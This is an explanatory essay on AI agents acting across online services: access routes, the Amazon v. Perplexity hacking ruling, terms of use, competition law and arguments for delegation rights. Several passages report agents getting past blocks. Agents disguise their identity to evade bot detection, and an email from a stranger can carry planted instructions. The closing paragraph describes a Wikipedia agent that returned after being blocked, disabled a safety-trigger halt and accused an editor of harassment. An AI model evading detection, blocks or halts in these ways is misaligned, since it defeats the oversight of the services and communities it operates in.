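# Interoperability and access rights for AI agents acting across services

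## What does it take for an AI agent to act across services?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other software to carry out a person's request. For example, if someone asks for a restaurant table on Friday, the agent opens the restaurant's booking site, picks a time and fills in the form. The user is the person the agent acts for, and the agent works in the user's own accounts. The agent provider is the company that builds or runs the agent. The service is the bank, shop, app or platform where the agent acts, and someone other than the agent provider runs it. Most disputes over agents start because the user wants the agent to have access to the account, but the service would often rather keep it out.

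Interoperability is the ability of one company's product to work with another's without a separate agreement for each pair. Email is interoperable, so people can write to a friend without knowing which mail program the friend uses. Most online accounts lack this ability. Companies built them as websites and apps for people to use, and for years most automated visitors came to collect data in bulk. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that an agent with a user's authority differs from those earlier bots. The bots mostly did things no single customer could do, such as harvesting a competitor's prices, while an agent can stay within what its user is able and entitled to do, though they acknowledge that it can also work at a superhuman scale. In their account, agents were too weak for this difference to matter until late 2025,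 and since then the main limit on them has been whether other companies let them in. Pattison and colleagues advocate for user access, but the usage figures support their claim about what agents are able to do.

Meta opened its agent, Muse, to the public on September 8, 2026. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). A quarter of them use it daily, which would be about 2.5 million people. Shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase above $200. These are the company's own figures, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave on an earnings call, according to Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, came out the same month for subscribers paying $100 a month. They browse the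 web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. On December 2, OpenAI extended them to its $20 plan and, for the first time, to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

### Three routes into a service

The cleanest way for an agent to use a service is through an API, an interface that lets one program request data or actions from another in a fixed format. An airline's API might offer one function that returns a booking and another that changes its date. But each service's API is different. If ten agents each need to work with a hundred services, and every pair needs its own connector, that takes a thousand connectors. If they all follow one published set of rules, each agent and each service needs only one adapter, for a total of 110.

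An open protocol is a set of rules that is free for anyone to implement, and two matter most for agents. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a service lists the data an agent can fetch ("resources") and the functions it can run ("tools"), and the agent's software calls them in a standard message format. With Agent2Agent (A2A), an agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send it tasks. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, point out that the agent receiving a task need not reveal its plans, tools or prompts to the agent that sent it, which protects its owner's secrets but makes it harder to work out afterwards who caused a mistake.

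Huawei already uses A2A on phones to connect Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, with agents inside individual apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Tencent is connecting WeChat to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers in the same way, so that a user can start a message or a call by asking the phone. The foundation now hosts both protocols.

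The second route, screen automation, needs no API. The agent operates a site or app through simulated taps, clicks and typing, inside a session where the user has already logged in. Pattison and colleagues describe agents that control a logged-in browser directly, work through a browser plug-in, or use authenticated cookies supplied by the user, which are small files that let a site recognise a returning customer without asking for the password again. The browser can also run away from the user's own machine. Each Dot gets its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). To the service, the agent can look like an ordinary customer. Services respond with bot detection and with terms that forbid automated access, but agent providers find ways past the detection, and a few platforms have gone to court.

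The third route is through the phone's operating system. On Android, Google offers AppFunctions. An app's developer marks certain functions as available, Android keeps an index of them, and an assistant such as Google's Gemini finds the right one and runs it on the device. Apple's App Intents does a similar job for Siri. For apps without this kind of integration, Google is also developing a system that lets Gemini operate the app's screens by itself. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) describes this to developers as reach "with zero code". This is the second route, except that the company operating the screen also makes the operating system.

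Who decides whether an agent can act depends on the route it uses. With an API, the service chooses what to offer and to whom. With screen automation, nobody has to agree in advance, though the service can try to detect the agent and block it. On a phone, the app's developer decides which functions exist, and the maker of the operating system decides which assistants may call them. According to Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions*, a caller needs a special system permission, and during the experimental phase only a limited number of apps and assistants can use the full AppFunctions pipeline. Whether rival assistants should get the same access as the phone maker's own is still under debate in the EU.

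Agents tend to do better when they can use an API. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) compared agents that browsed websites page by page with agents that used an API or a searchable index of the site's content. The browsing agents scored 9 points lower on average on F1, a measure that rewards finding the right items and penalises including wrong ones. The models in that test are now old, and the gap may well have narrowed. But through an API, agents can only do what the service has chosen to make available. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), which mostly favours APIs, gives the example of a daily job in office software that looks up one employee's urgent incidents and emails him the details. A person or an agent can set this up on screen, but the platform's public APIs do not include the function.

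Osmonbekov reports that Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, expects agents to eventually stop navigating every site "like a human." Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for customers' agents to deal with businesses' agents. Li also expects adoption to be uneven, because some businesses don't want to give up their direct relationship with customers. As long as those businesses hold back, agents will keep navigating their sites through the screen, as people do.

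### What a password gives away

An agent that can get into a service may still not be allowed to act there. Read access is permission to see data, and write access is permission to change something, such as by sending a payment. Android Developers publishes sample functions that include one that searches a user's email and returns summaries (read) and another that puts an event in the calendar (write). MCP's distinction between resources and tools does not quite match the one between read and write access, since a tool may only look something up.

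Authentication, which proves who is calling, is separate from authorisation, which establishes what the caller is allowed to do. A bank may be certain that a request comes from a particular customer's agent without knowing whether the customer agreed to the payment. Protocols provide only limited help with this. Xiong and colleagues point out that an agent can learn how to use a tool from its description, but the description doesn't make any particular use authorised or safe. The MCP specification requires the agent's software to get the user's explicit consent before running any tool, but it also states that the protocol cannot enforce this.

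That "MUST" also binds only those who adopt MCP, a voluntary standard that services have no legal duty to follow. An access mandate, like the one European law placed on banks, is a legal duty on a service to let outsiders connect on stated terms. Without a common technical standard, a mandate gives everyone a right to connect, but connections differ from one service to the next. Services that share a standard can still refuse compatible connections if no mandate applies.

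When a service offers no API to outsiders, the traditional workaround is screen scraping. The user gives a company their username and password. The company's program logs in as the user, loads the pages meant for people, and extracts the relevant figures from the layout. Budgeting apps collected bank balances this way.

A password has no built-in limits, so a company that is given one only to check an account balance can also read every statement, and quite possibly send money or change the contact address. The bank cannot tell from the login that it came from a program run by someone else. The password still works after the job is done, and the user's only sure way to withdraw it is to change it, which also cuts off every other company using it. Banks often require a second check before a payment, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

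*Delegation Rights* (2026) defines delegation as a user's grant of some of their own powers to an agent. The grant should be revocable and limited in scope, leave the user as the party to the contract, and cover only how the user's existing rights are exercised, without adding new ones. If the user cannot revoke it, the paper argues, delegation starts to resemble handing over the account. A shared password does badly on nearly all of these criteria. A token, which is a digital pass that the agent presents in place of the password, does better because it is limited in scope and time. Screen automation falls between the two. The user may never reveal the password, but an agent inside a logged-in session can usually do whatever the session allows.

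### Ana moves her flight

Suppose Ana's meeting has just run over and now conflicts with her Thursday flight. She tells her agent to move the flight to Friday and pay up to €150 extra. The agent must read her email, change her calendar, act in her airline account and pay from her bank. Сизов (2026) reported in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* that email and calendar connections are already among the popular uses of Muse, and that its purchases run through Plaid, a company that links payment apps to customers' bank accounts.

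The agent starts by searching Ana's email for the booking reference, which requires only read access. Her mail provider could block this by offering its search function only to some agents, and on a phone the maker of the operating system could withhold permission. The agent might pick up last year's booking by mistake. Worse, it might follow instructions written for agents in a message a stranger has sent her. Her mailbox also holds the password-reset links for most of her other accounts, so read access to her email can lead to write access to those accounts.

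The agent needs write access to Ana's calendar, which her employer could refuse if it is a work calendar. The most likely error in this seemingly low-stakes step is updating the calendar before the airline confirms the change. If the agent moves the entry to Friday and the airline then refuses the change, Ana may miss her Thursday flight because it is no longer on her calendar.

The agent will probably have to use the airline's website. The airline could refuse it access under terms that ban bots or the sharing of logins. The security company that filters the airline's traffic could also refuse, though Ana has never heard of that company and has no contract with it. The phone's own assistant might not help either. According to McCullough, Google's February 2026 preview of Gemini's control of app screens covered selected food delivery, grocery and rideshare apps in the US and Korea, but no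 airlines. If the agent does get in, it could move the wrong leg of a return trip, or give up the Thursday seat before securing one on Friday.

The next step is payment, which the bank or any company connecting the agent to the account could refuse. Ana might also get a last chance to refuse, since some agents stop for confirmation. McCullough writes that Gemini, for example, alerts users before a purchase. The agent might pay twice after a page fails to load. Or the bank might block the payment as suspicious after the airline has released the old seat, leaving Ana without a flight.

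The €150 limit is the weakest part of the arrangement because it exists only in what Ana told her agent. If the fare difference is €130 and the agent overlooks a €60 change fee, the airline sees a customer accept a price of €190, and the bank sees a valid payment from the right account. Neither has a record of the limit, so neither has a reason to stop the payment. The best evidence that Ana set a limit is probably in the agent provider's own logs.

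Ana's case raises questions of access, identity, permission and loss. May the airline refuse her agent when it would have served Ana herself? How can the airline tell which agent is calling and that Ana sent it? How can she grant these few powers, with the €150 limit attached, and withdraw them once the flight is changed? Does the extra €40 fall on Ana, the agent provider, the airline or the bank?

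## Can a service lawfully turn away an agent its user has sent?

In the US, Ana's airline can probably refuse her agent. It can forbid agents in its terms of use and block the ones it detects. Since August 2026, however, services have found it harder to use anti-hacking law to keep agents out, at least when the agent works through a browser on the user's own computer. In the EU, a dominant company may need a good reason to refuse, though few airlines are likely to count as dominant.

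### Amazon v. Perplexity

The August ruling came in a case between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI startup that makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. According to Judge Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, when a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer then requests the next page from Amazon.

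Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and it repeated this after the launch. Browsers send each site a short label, called a user-agent string, that describes the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to give the Assistant its own label, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon still identified and blocked the Assistant at first, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the user-agent string.

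In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA is mostly a criminal law, but companies can also sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer (which covers almost anything connected to the internet) without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do. It also had to show that Perplexity obtained information and that the access caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

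On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She counted the hours Amazon's employees had spent building tools to block Comet towards the $5,000 loss requirement. She banned the Assistant from Amazon and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The ban never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and vacated it on August 4.

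### Who "accesses" the account?

The three appeals judges decided the case on the meaning of "access". The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which in federal law means a person or an organisation such as a company. The Assistant is neither, however advanced, so the judges treated it as a tool. They then had to decide whether Perplexity was using that tool to access Amazon's computers.

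In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or part of it, such as a file or database. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon's servers, while Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back directions. The judges concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter them. Amazon's claim was therefore likely to fail whether or not the access was authorised.

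The judges found support in the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon, a customer who asked it to buy batteries might be guilty of helping. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes the argument that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union made to the court in April that Amazon's reading would also deter journalists and researchers whose work serves the public.

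The California claim failed for the same reason. That statute defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, but it too applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. The judges also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and it raised security risks. But only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon.

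Two earlier cases resembled this one. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which Judge Chesney had relied on, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to send messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. The users had agreed to the messages, but the court said their consent was not enough once Facebook had refused. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that recorded what Facebook had already sent to the user's screen.

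The appeals judges thought that neither case fitted. The Assistant does more than BrandTotal's extension, because it navigates the site instead of recording what the user sees. They wrote that the court in *Power Ventures* had assumed access without discussing it and had focused on authorisation. That is accurate, but Power could not have been liable unless it had accessed Facebook's computers, so the finding of liability depended on that assumption. This seems to be the weakest step in the appeals judges' opinion. McCarthy welcomes the result but acknowledges that it leaves *Power Ventures* standing (*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

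Courts had already narrowed the part of the CFAA that deals with authorisation. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who searched a number-plate database for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, the justices worried about turning every breach of a website's terms into a crime. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit then held that collecting data from public web pages was probably not access "without authorization", since anyone may visit a public page.

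Neither decision settled the law on access behind a login, where most agents work. An Amazon account needs a password, and Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out. If the Ninth Circuit had found that Perplexity itself was accessing those accounts, it would have had to address *Power Ventures* directly.

### The same agent in the cloud

The judges wrote that they did not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and limited their holding to the product and evidence before them. They left open whether Perplexity could control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself would be gaining access.

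Suppose Ana's agent runs on a computer in the agent provider's data centre, as each of OpenAI's Dots does. The agent is still a tool, and Ana still asked for the flight change, but the provider's machine now sends the requests to the airline, so the provider can't rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers that they face less risk under the CFAA if the user's device stays the point of contact. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) also warns that providers could still be liable for agents that contact a site's servers directly or act with more autonomy. If a court decided that the provider was accessing the airline's computers, the provider would be in a difficult position under *Power Ventures*, because Ana's consent would probably not protect it if it carried on after the airline had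 told it to stop.

The provider could reasonably cite a copyright case about Cablevision, which Eric Goldman, a law professor, compares to this problem in his comments on McCarthy's analysis. Cablevision, a cable company, ran video recorders remotely for its customers. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button, even though the company owned the machines. The lenity argument would also still apply, since Ana would be as much an accomplice with a cloud agent as with one on her laptop.

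On balance, a cloud agent is in a riskier legal position. This is odd, because the airline sells the same customer the same ticket whichever computer the browser runs on. If anything, the rule rewards providers for how they arrange their servers rather than how carefully their agents behave.

Amazon challenged the ruling on August 18, asking for a rehearing before 11 of the Ninth Circuit's judges. According to MediaPost, Amazon's main example was a user who tells the Assistant only to "order paper towels". Perplexity's software may then pick Amazon, present the user's stored credentials and click through the secured pages. Amazon argued that such a user never chose to visit its store, so Perplexity must be the one accessing it.

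This argument is stronger than it may first appear. Saying that the user accesses Amazon is natural when the user named Amazon, but less so when the agent chose the shop. But a user who has given an agent their Amazon login has presumably agreed to some shopping there. Amazon also objected that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026).

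The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported the petition. It argued that the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant and had left it very unclear when a company is responsible for its agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit denied the petition on September 10, leaving the August ruling in place.

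The lawsuit continues in the district court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers do. Because the judges tied their holding to the evidence they had, new facts about those servers could reopen the question of access.

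### Terms of use, trespass and blocking

The appeals judges added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray points to hiQ, which won its appeal under the CFAA and then lost on contract. The district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The two companies ended the case by agreeing to a judgment for $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

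A service will find it harder to enforce its terms against an agent provider, because it is usually the user who accepted them. If Ana's airline bans agents, Ana breaks her contract by sending one, but the provider may never have agreed to the airline's terms. The airline could argue that the provider induces customers to break their contracts, or bring a claim for unfair competition. It is unlikely to sue Ana, who is a paying customer and has caused it almost no loss. But it could close her account, and she might lose her frequent-flyer points.

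Goldman sees a problem whichever way courts go. If they enforce every such term, people will have to check each site's rules or risk breaking them by accident. If they don't, a service that has clearly said no has little legal backing, even though services need some legal power to fend off hostile traffic. Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets, even though the brokers probably ran the software themselves. Amazon may have a similar claim against Perplexity.

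An older ground for refusal is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a California federal court applied it to Bidder's Edge, which collected auction listings from many sites. The company sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, no more than 2% of eBay's traffic. The judge still ordered it to stop, partly because other companies might do the same if he allowed it, and together they could overload the site.

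California's highest court set a stricter test in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six rounds of critical emails to thousands of the company's staff. Intel said the emails wasted staff time, but the court held that there was no trespass unless they damaged Intel's computers or impaired how the computers worked. An agent that changes one flight loads roughly the pages Ana would have loaded herself, so the airline would struggle to show any impairment. Its case would be stronger against agents that check thousands of fares every minute, since the court accepted that a threat of overload could be enough.

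Services can also block agents without going to court. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse on September 20, after Meta declined Amazon's request to be removed from the product. Muse users who tried to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the Conditions of Use that customers had accepted. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons.

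Constantin reports that, according to Amazon, Muse does not identify itself while browsing, appears to capture and store customers' credentials, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see passwords or payment details, which go into secure storage. Amazon also argues more broadly that agents should respect a business's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. That argument would apply even to an agent with perfect security. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

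The Perplexity ruling does not prevent a service from turning away a user's agent. The judges held that Perplexity was probably not violating the CFAA, the law against hacking, but they did not hold that Amazon must let the Assistant in. A user whose agent is blocked has no claim under the CFAA and usually has none under the contract, since the service wrote it. Competition law is currently the main legal limit on a service's freedom to block agents.

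### When refusing is anti-competitive

US competition law gives agent providers little help. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T complained that Verizon, which owned the local network, was giving rival phone companies poor access to it. The Supreme Court rejected the claim. It reasoned that companies invest less if they must share what they build, that judges are badly placed to set the terms of sharing, and that forcing rivals to deal with one another may help them collude.

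The Court left a narrow exception for cases like *Aspen Skiing* (1985). In that case, the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains had for years sold a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell tickets to its rival, even at the full retail price. Since it was giving up sales, it probably hoped to gain more by weakening its competitor.

A federal judge applied these ideas to APIs in *FTC v. Facebook* (2021). He held that Facebook could lawfully have a general policy of refusing its API to competitors, though cutting off a particular app that already had access might be different. Amazon refused Perplexity before Comet launched, so there was no earlier arrangement to end. A service that opened an API to agents and later shut out one successful rival would take more of a risk, so US law gives a cautious service some reason never to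 open one.

EU law is stricter with dominant companies. Under Article 102 of the EU's main treaty, a refusal to deal can be an abuse of a dominant position. For many years the leading test came from *Bronner* (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set requirements that few companies can meet. A company seeking access had to show that it could not do business without that access, that the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from it, and that the refusal had no objective justification.

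The Court relaxed the test for digital platforms in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto (C-233/23). Android Auto puts a phone's apps on a car's dashboard screen. In 2018, the energy company Enel asked Google to make Android Auto work with JuicePass, an app for finding and booking charging points. Google said only media and messaging apps were compatible, and later cited security and the effort of building a new template. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €100 million.

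The Court held that a company cannot rely on the *Bronner* requirement of indispensability if it built its platform for outside developers as well as for its own business. Refusing a developer access can then be an abuse even if the developer's app would be viable without it, so long as access would make the app more attractive to consumers. The refusal can also be an abuse even if the app kept growing in the meantime, provided the refusal was capable of harming competition.

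Google could still justify a refusal if opening the platform to the app would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible. If the only obstacle was that no template existed yet, Google had to develop one within a reasonable time and could ask for a fair contribution to the cost.

The judgment could help agent providers, but only against some services. Makers of phone operating systems have clearly built platforms for outside developers. A shop or an airline that has never offered an API would argue that it built its website for its own customers, so the stricter *Bronner* test still applies. A provider would also have to prove that the service is dominant, which rules out most airlines. These cases are also slow. Enel made its request in 2018, and the Court answered the legal question more than six years later.

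In October 2025, Meta changed the terms of the API that businesses use to send and receive WhatsApp messages. The new terms barred companies whose main product was a general AI chatbot, though a shop could still use AI to answer its customers. Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. Meta said the chatbots strained systems it had designed for other purposes. The European Commission opened an investigation in December and proposed interim measures in February 2026. It can impose such measures before a final decision if there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious harm to competition.

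In June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival chatbots. Under EU law, a company must obey such an order while challenging it, unless the court suspends the order. The facts resemble *Aspen Skiing* more than *Amazon v. Perplexity*, because Meta had allowed the chatbots on WhatsApp and then excluded them. The chatbots also regained less access than Ana's agent would need. People can message a rival's chatbot on WhatsApp as they would message a business, but the chatbot cannot read or send messages in their own accounts.

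## Should the right to use a service include the right to send an agent?

Services are mostly free to refuse a user's agent. Pattison and colleagues argue that they shouldn't be, and propose three principles for deciding when a refusal is fair. Under the delegation principle, anyone allowed to use a service may normally use it through an agent. The transparency principle requires agents to identify themselves and the people they act for, and services to disclose which agents they block and why. Under proportional restriction, a service may block agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means that would work.

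Under these principles, Ana's airline would have to let her agent change the flight. The agent could not pretend to be Ana. If the airline had evidence of fraud, it could add a check before payment. On sites that people can visit anonymously, an agent would only have to show that somebody had authorised it, without naming them.

The argument for these principles is fairly strong for shops and airlines. It is weaker for newspapers that depend on advertising, and it applies poorly to places where people go to be among other people.

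### Why Ana's agent might share her rights

Applied to Ana's flight, the argument for delegation runs roughly as follows:

1. Ana is entitled to change her flight on the airline's website.
2. An agent that changes it for her is using her entitlement and claims none of its own.
3. So an airline that blocks the agent interferes with something Ana is entitled to do.
4. A service may have good reason to stop customers lending their accounts to other people, who might otherwise have paid for their own. An AI agent gains nothing for itself, so this reason doesn't apply to it.

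Pattison and colleagues conclude that there should be a strong presumption against blocking, which the airline can overcome by pointing to a concrete harm.

The airline could object that Ana is only entitled to change the flight herself. Some entitlements do work like this. A student can't send someone else to sit an exam, because the exam is supposed to test the student. An airline that just wants to sell seats has a weaker reason to care who makes the change. It can't refute the delegation principle by citing its terms of use, because the principle is a moral claim about which conditions a service should be able to attach to an account.

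Pattison and colleagues draw on medical ethics to explain why blocking an agent interferes with its user. When a patient can't make decisions, a relative may decide for them, and a hospital that ignores the relative overrides the patient. But that patient has no other way to decide, whereas Ana could change the flight herself in ten minutes. If the airline blocks her agent, she loses time and convenience. The comparison works better for someone who can't use the website at all, perhaps because of a disability.

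Browsers are a closer comparison. Pattison and colleagues argue that a site shouldn't turn people away for using the wrong browser, and that an agent is another piece of software the user has chosen to reach the site. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed in the Perplexity case with Firefox maker Mozilla and others, also opposes giving companies a veto over how people reach their websites. The comparison is almost literal for Comet, which is a browser. But an agent told to find cheap batteries may pick the shop, the brand and the seller, which a browser doesn't do.

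Pattison and colleagues also mention screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, and ad blockers. Both come between a site and its users, and the law has long protected both. However, a site can generally turn away visitors who use an ad blocker, and many do. Ad blockers are therefore a precedent for a right to try using an agent, but not for a right to make the site accept it.

### What does the agent provider gain?

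The weakest premise is that an agent gains nothing for itself. The software gains nothing, but the company that runs it may gain a great deal. Osmonbekov reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Consumers can use the basic version free. Meta already earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its apps, and Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more per user. Meta also gains influence over which sellers people find, because someone who begins every purchase by asking Muse may stop caring which shop the product comes from.

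Providers can gain data too. EFF, which sided with Perplexity, acknowledges that Comet may send Perplexity relevant browsing history and information about the page, though never the password. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents over 2,200 US publishers, told the court that no principle seemed to limit what Perplexity could do with the information it collected. Some providers set their own limits. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, reports that Meta promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising.

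The premise is therefore false if it covers agent providers, but this weakens the conclusion less than it might seem to. Browser makers profit from their browsers, and few people think this entitles a site to ban Chrome. Estate agents take commissions, and people may still act through them. The law of agency requires agents to be loyal to their clients, and Pattison and colleagues want to hold AI agents to that standard. An agent that collected training data for its provider while running Ana's errand would exceed its authority. An agent that chose a worse flight because the airline paid commission would presumably also be disloyal. In both cases, though, the grounds for complaint are mainly Ana's, and she can switch to another provider.

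The provider's gain matters more to the service if the provider would otherwise have been a paying customer. Perplexity would not have bought batteries from Amazon for itself, but it does pay for journalism. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity*, lists Le Monde and the Los Angeles Times among Perplexity's deals. Digital Content Next, a trade group for publishers, argued that the content Perplexity obtains through Comet might otherwise cost it millions of dollars in licences. A newspaper loses little when one subscriber's agent reads one article, but much more if the provider keeps every article that its users' agents open.

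If the law required shops to admit Muse, they could no longer threaten to shut it out, so they would have little power to negotiate Meta's commission. A right of access would probably also need a rule on what providers can charge, and none of the three principles includes one.

### "It's our website"

Services can object that they own the servers, so they can choose who uses them. The News/Media Alliance argues that users cannot "pass along" their access once the owner has refused a third party, because the right to authorise access belongs to the owner. On this view, Ana may send an agent only if the airline has reached an agreement with the agent's provider.

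Pattison and colleagues reply that platforms tend to call themselves open and neutral when someone tries to hold them responsible for what their users do. A platform that claims to be neutral, they argue, shouldn't also dictate how people reach the content it hosts. This argument may work against a social network or Amazon's marketplace, but an airline sells its own seats and has never claimed to be neutral. A simpler reply is that ownership has always had limits. A restaurant owner can ban dogs but usually has to admit guide dogs. Whether agents deserve a similar exception depends on how much people lose without them and how much trouble the agents cause.

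*Delegation Rights* reaches a similar position through economics. It models a user, an agent provider and a service that must all invest before they can agree on terms. If the service can exclude agents at will, users and providers invest too little in making agents work well there, because the service could later block them or demand a large share of the gains. If users decide whether agents get access, providers invest too little in safety, because some of the harm falls on the service or on other people. The paper therefore favours certification. A service could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but it could refuse any agent that failed to meet the requirements. The simulations use assumed numbers, so they illustrate the trade-off between the two problems but do not measure either.

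### Traffic, scrapers and advertising

Agents can cost more to serve than people do. Pattison and colleagues have heard from platforms that an agent responding to a single query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user. The figure is second-hand and comes from companies with an interest in the answer, and the ratio must vary a lot between tasks. An agent choosing a restaurant might open dozens of pages of reviews, while Ana's agent only has to change one booking. Pattison and colleagues accept server load as a legitimate reason to restrict agents, but not to exclude them indiscriminately.

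Publishers also fear that companies collecting text to train AI models will disguise their scrapers as users' agents. According to data from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, training scrapers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as users' agents in 2025. The ratio may well have fallen since Muse and Dots came out. Digital Content Next warned that an agent with one subscriber's login could extract everything that subscriber can read.

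Pattison and colleagues would let services block scrapers and any agent that doesn't identify itself. Such blocking only helps if services can verify what an agent claims to be. But a publisher can also cap how many articles one account opens in a day, which would make bulk copying much harder whether a person or an agent is doing it.

Advertising is a harder objection. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* (2026) points out that Amazon's ad business depends on shoppers seeing ads while they browse. Publishers have much less money to lose but fewer other ways to earn it. As Digital Content Next told the court, advertisers pay for humans to see their ads. Salon, an online magazine, lost a mid-sized ad buyer who was worried about how many of the site's visitors weren't human.

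Pattison and colleagues suspect that protecting ad revenue is not a sufficient reason to block agents, since people are allowed to use ad blockers. They find complaints about lost ad revenue rather hollow when they come from large platforms, which publishers have long accused of reusing their content and taking their revenue. They also expect new sources of income, such as licences or tiny payments that agents could negotiate for each article without bothering the reader.

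This is a reasonable answer to Amazon, which still makes money when an agent buys something. It is less reassuring for a free newspaper, which may earn nothing from an agent's visit and could close before the tiny payments arrive. Pattison and colleagues would allow restrictions based on cost if ad revenue fell too fast for alternatives to develop. But that makes lost advertising a legitimate reason for restrictions in some cases, and they don't explain how large the loss would have to be.

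### Other people's messages, and places for people

Ana can delegate only her own rights, but her accounts also contain other people's information. If she asks an agent to summarise a group chat, her friends' messages may go to a company that none of them chose. She was allowed to read those messages, but her friends probably didn't expect her to share them with Meta or OpenAI. Pattison and colleagues count third parties' privacy as a legitimate ground for restricting agents' access. A messaging app might reasonably let agents send messages but limit how much of the history they can read.

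Some services may want to exclude agents altogether. In March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and creating articles on AI safety and forecasting. When volunteers flagged the writing as AI-generated, the account replied that it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, one editor silenced it with a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and another blocked the account. Within about a week the agent was back on its talk page, where it accused an editor of harassment. The string no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code.

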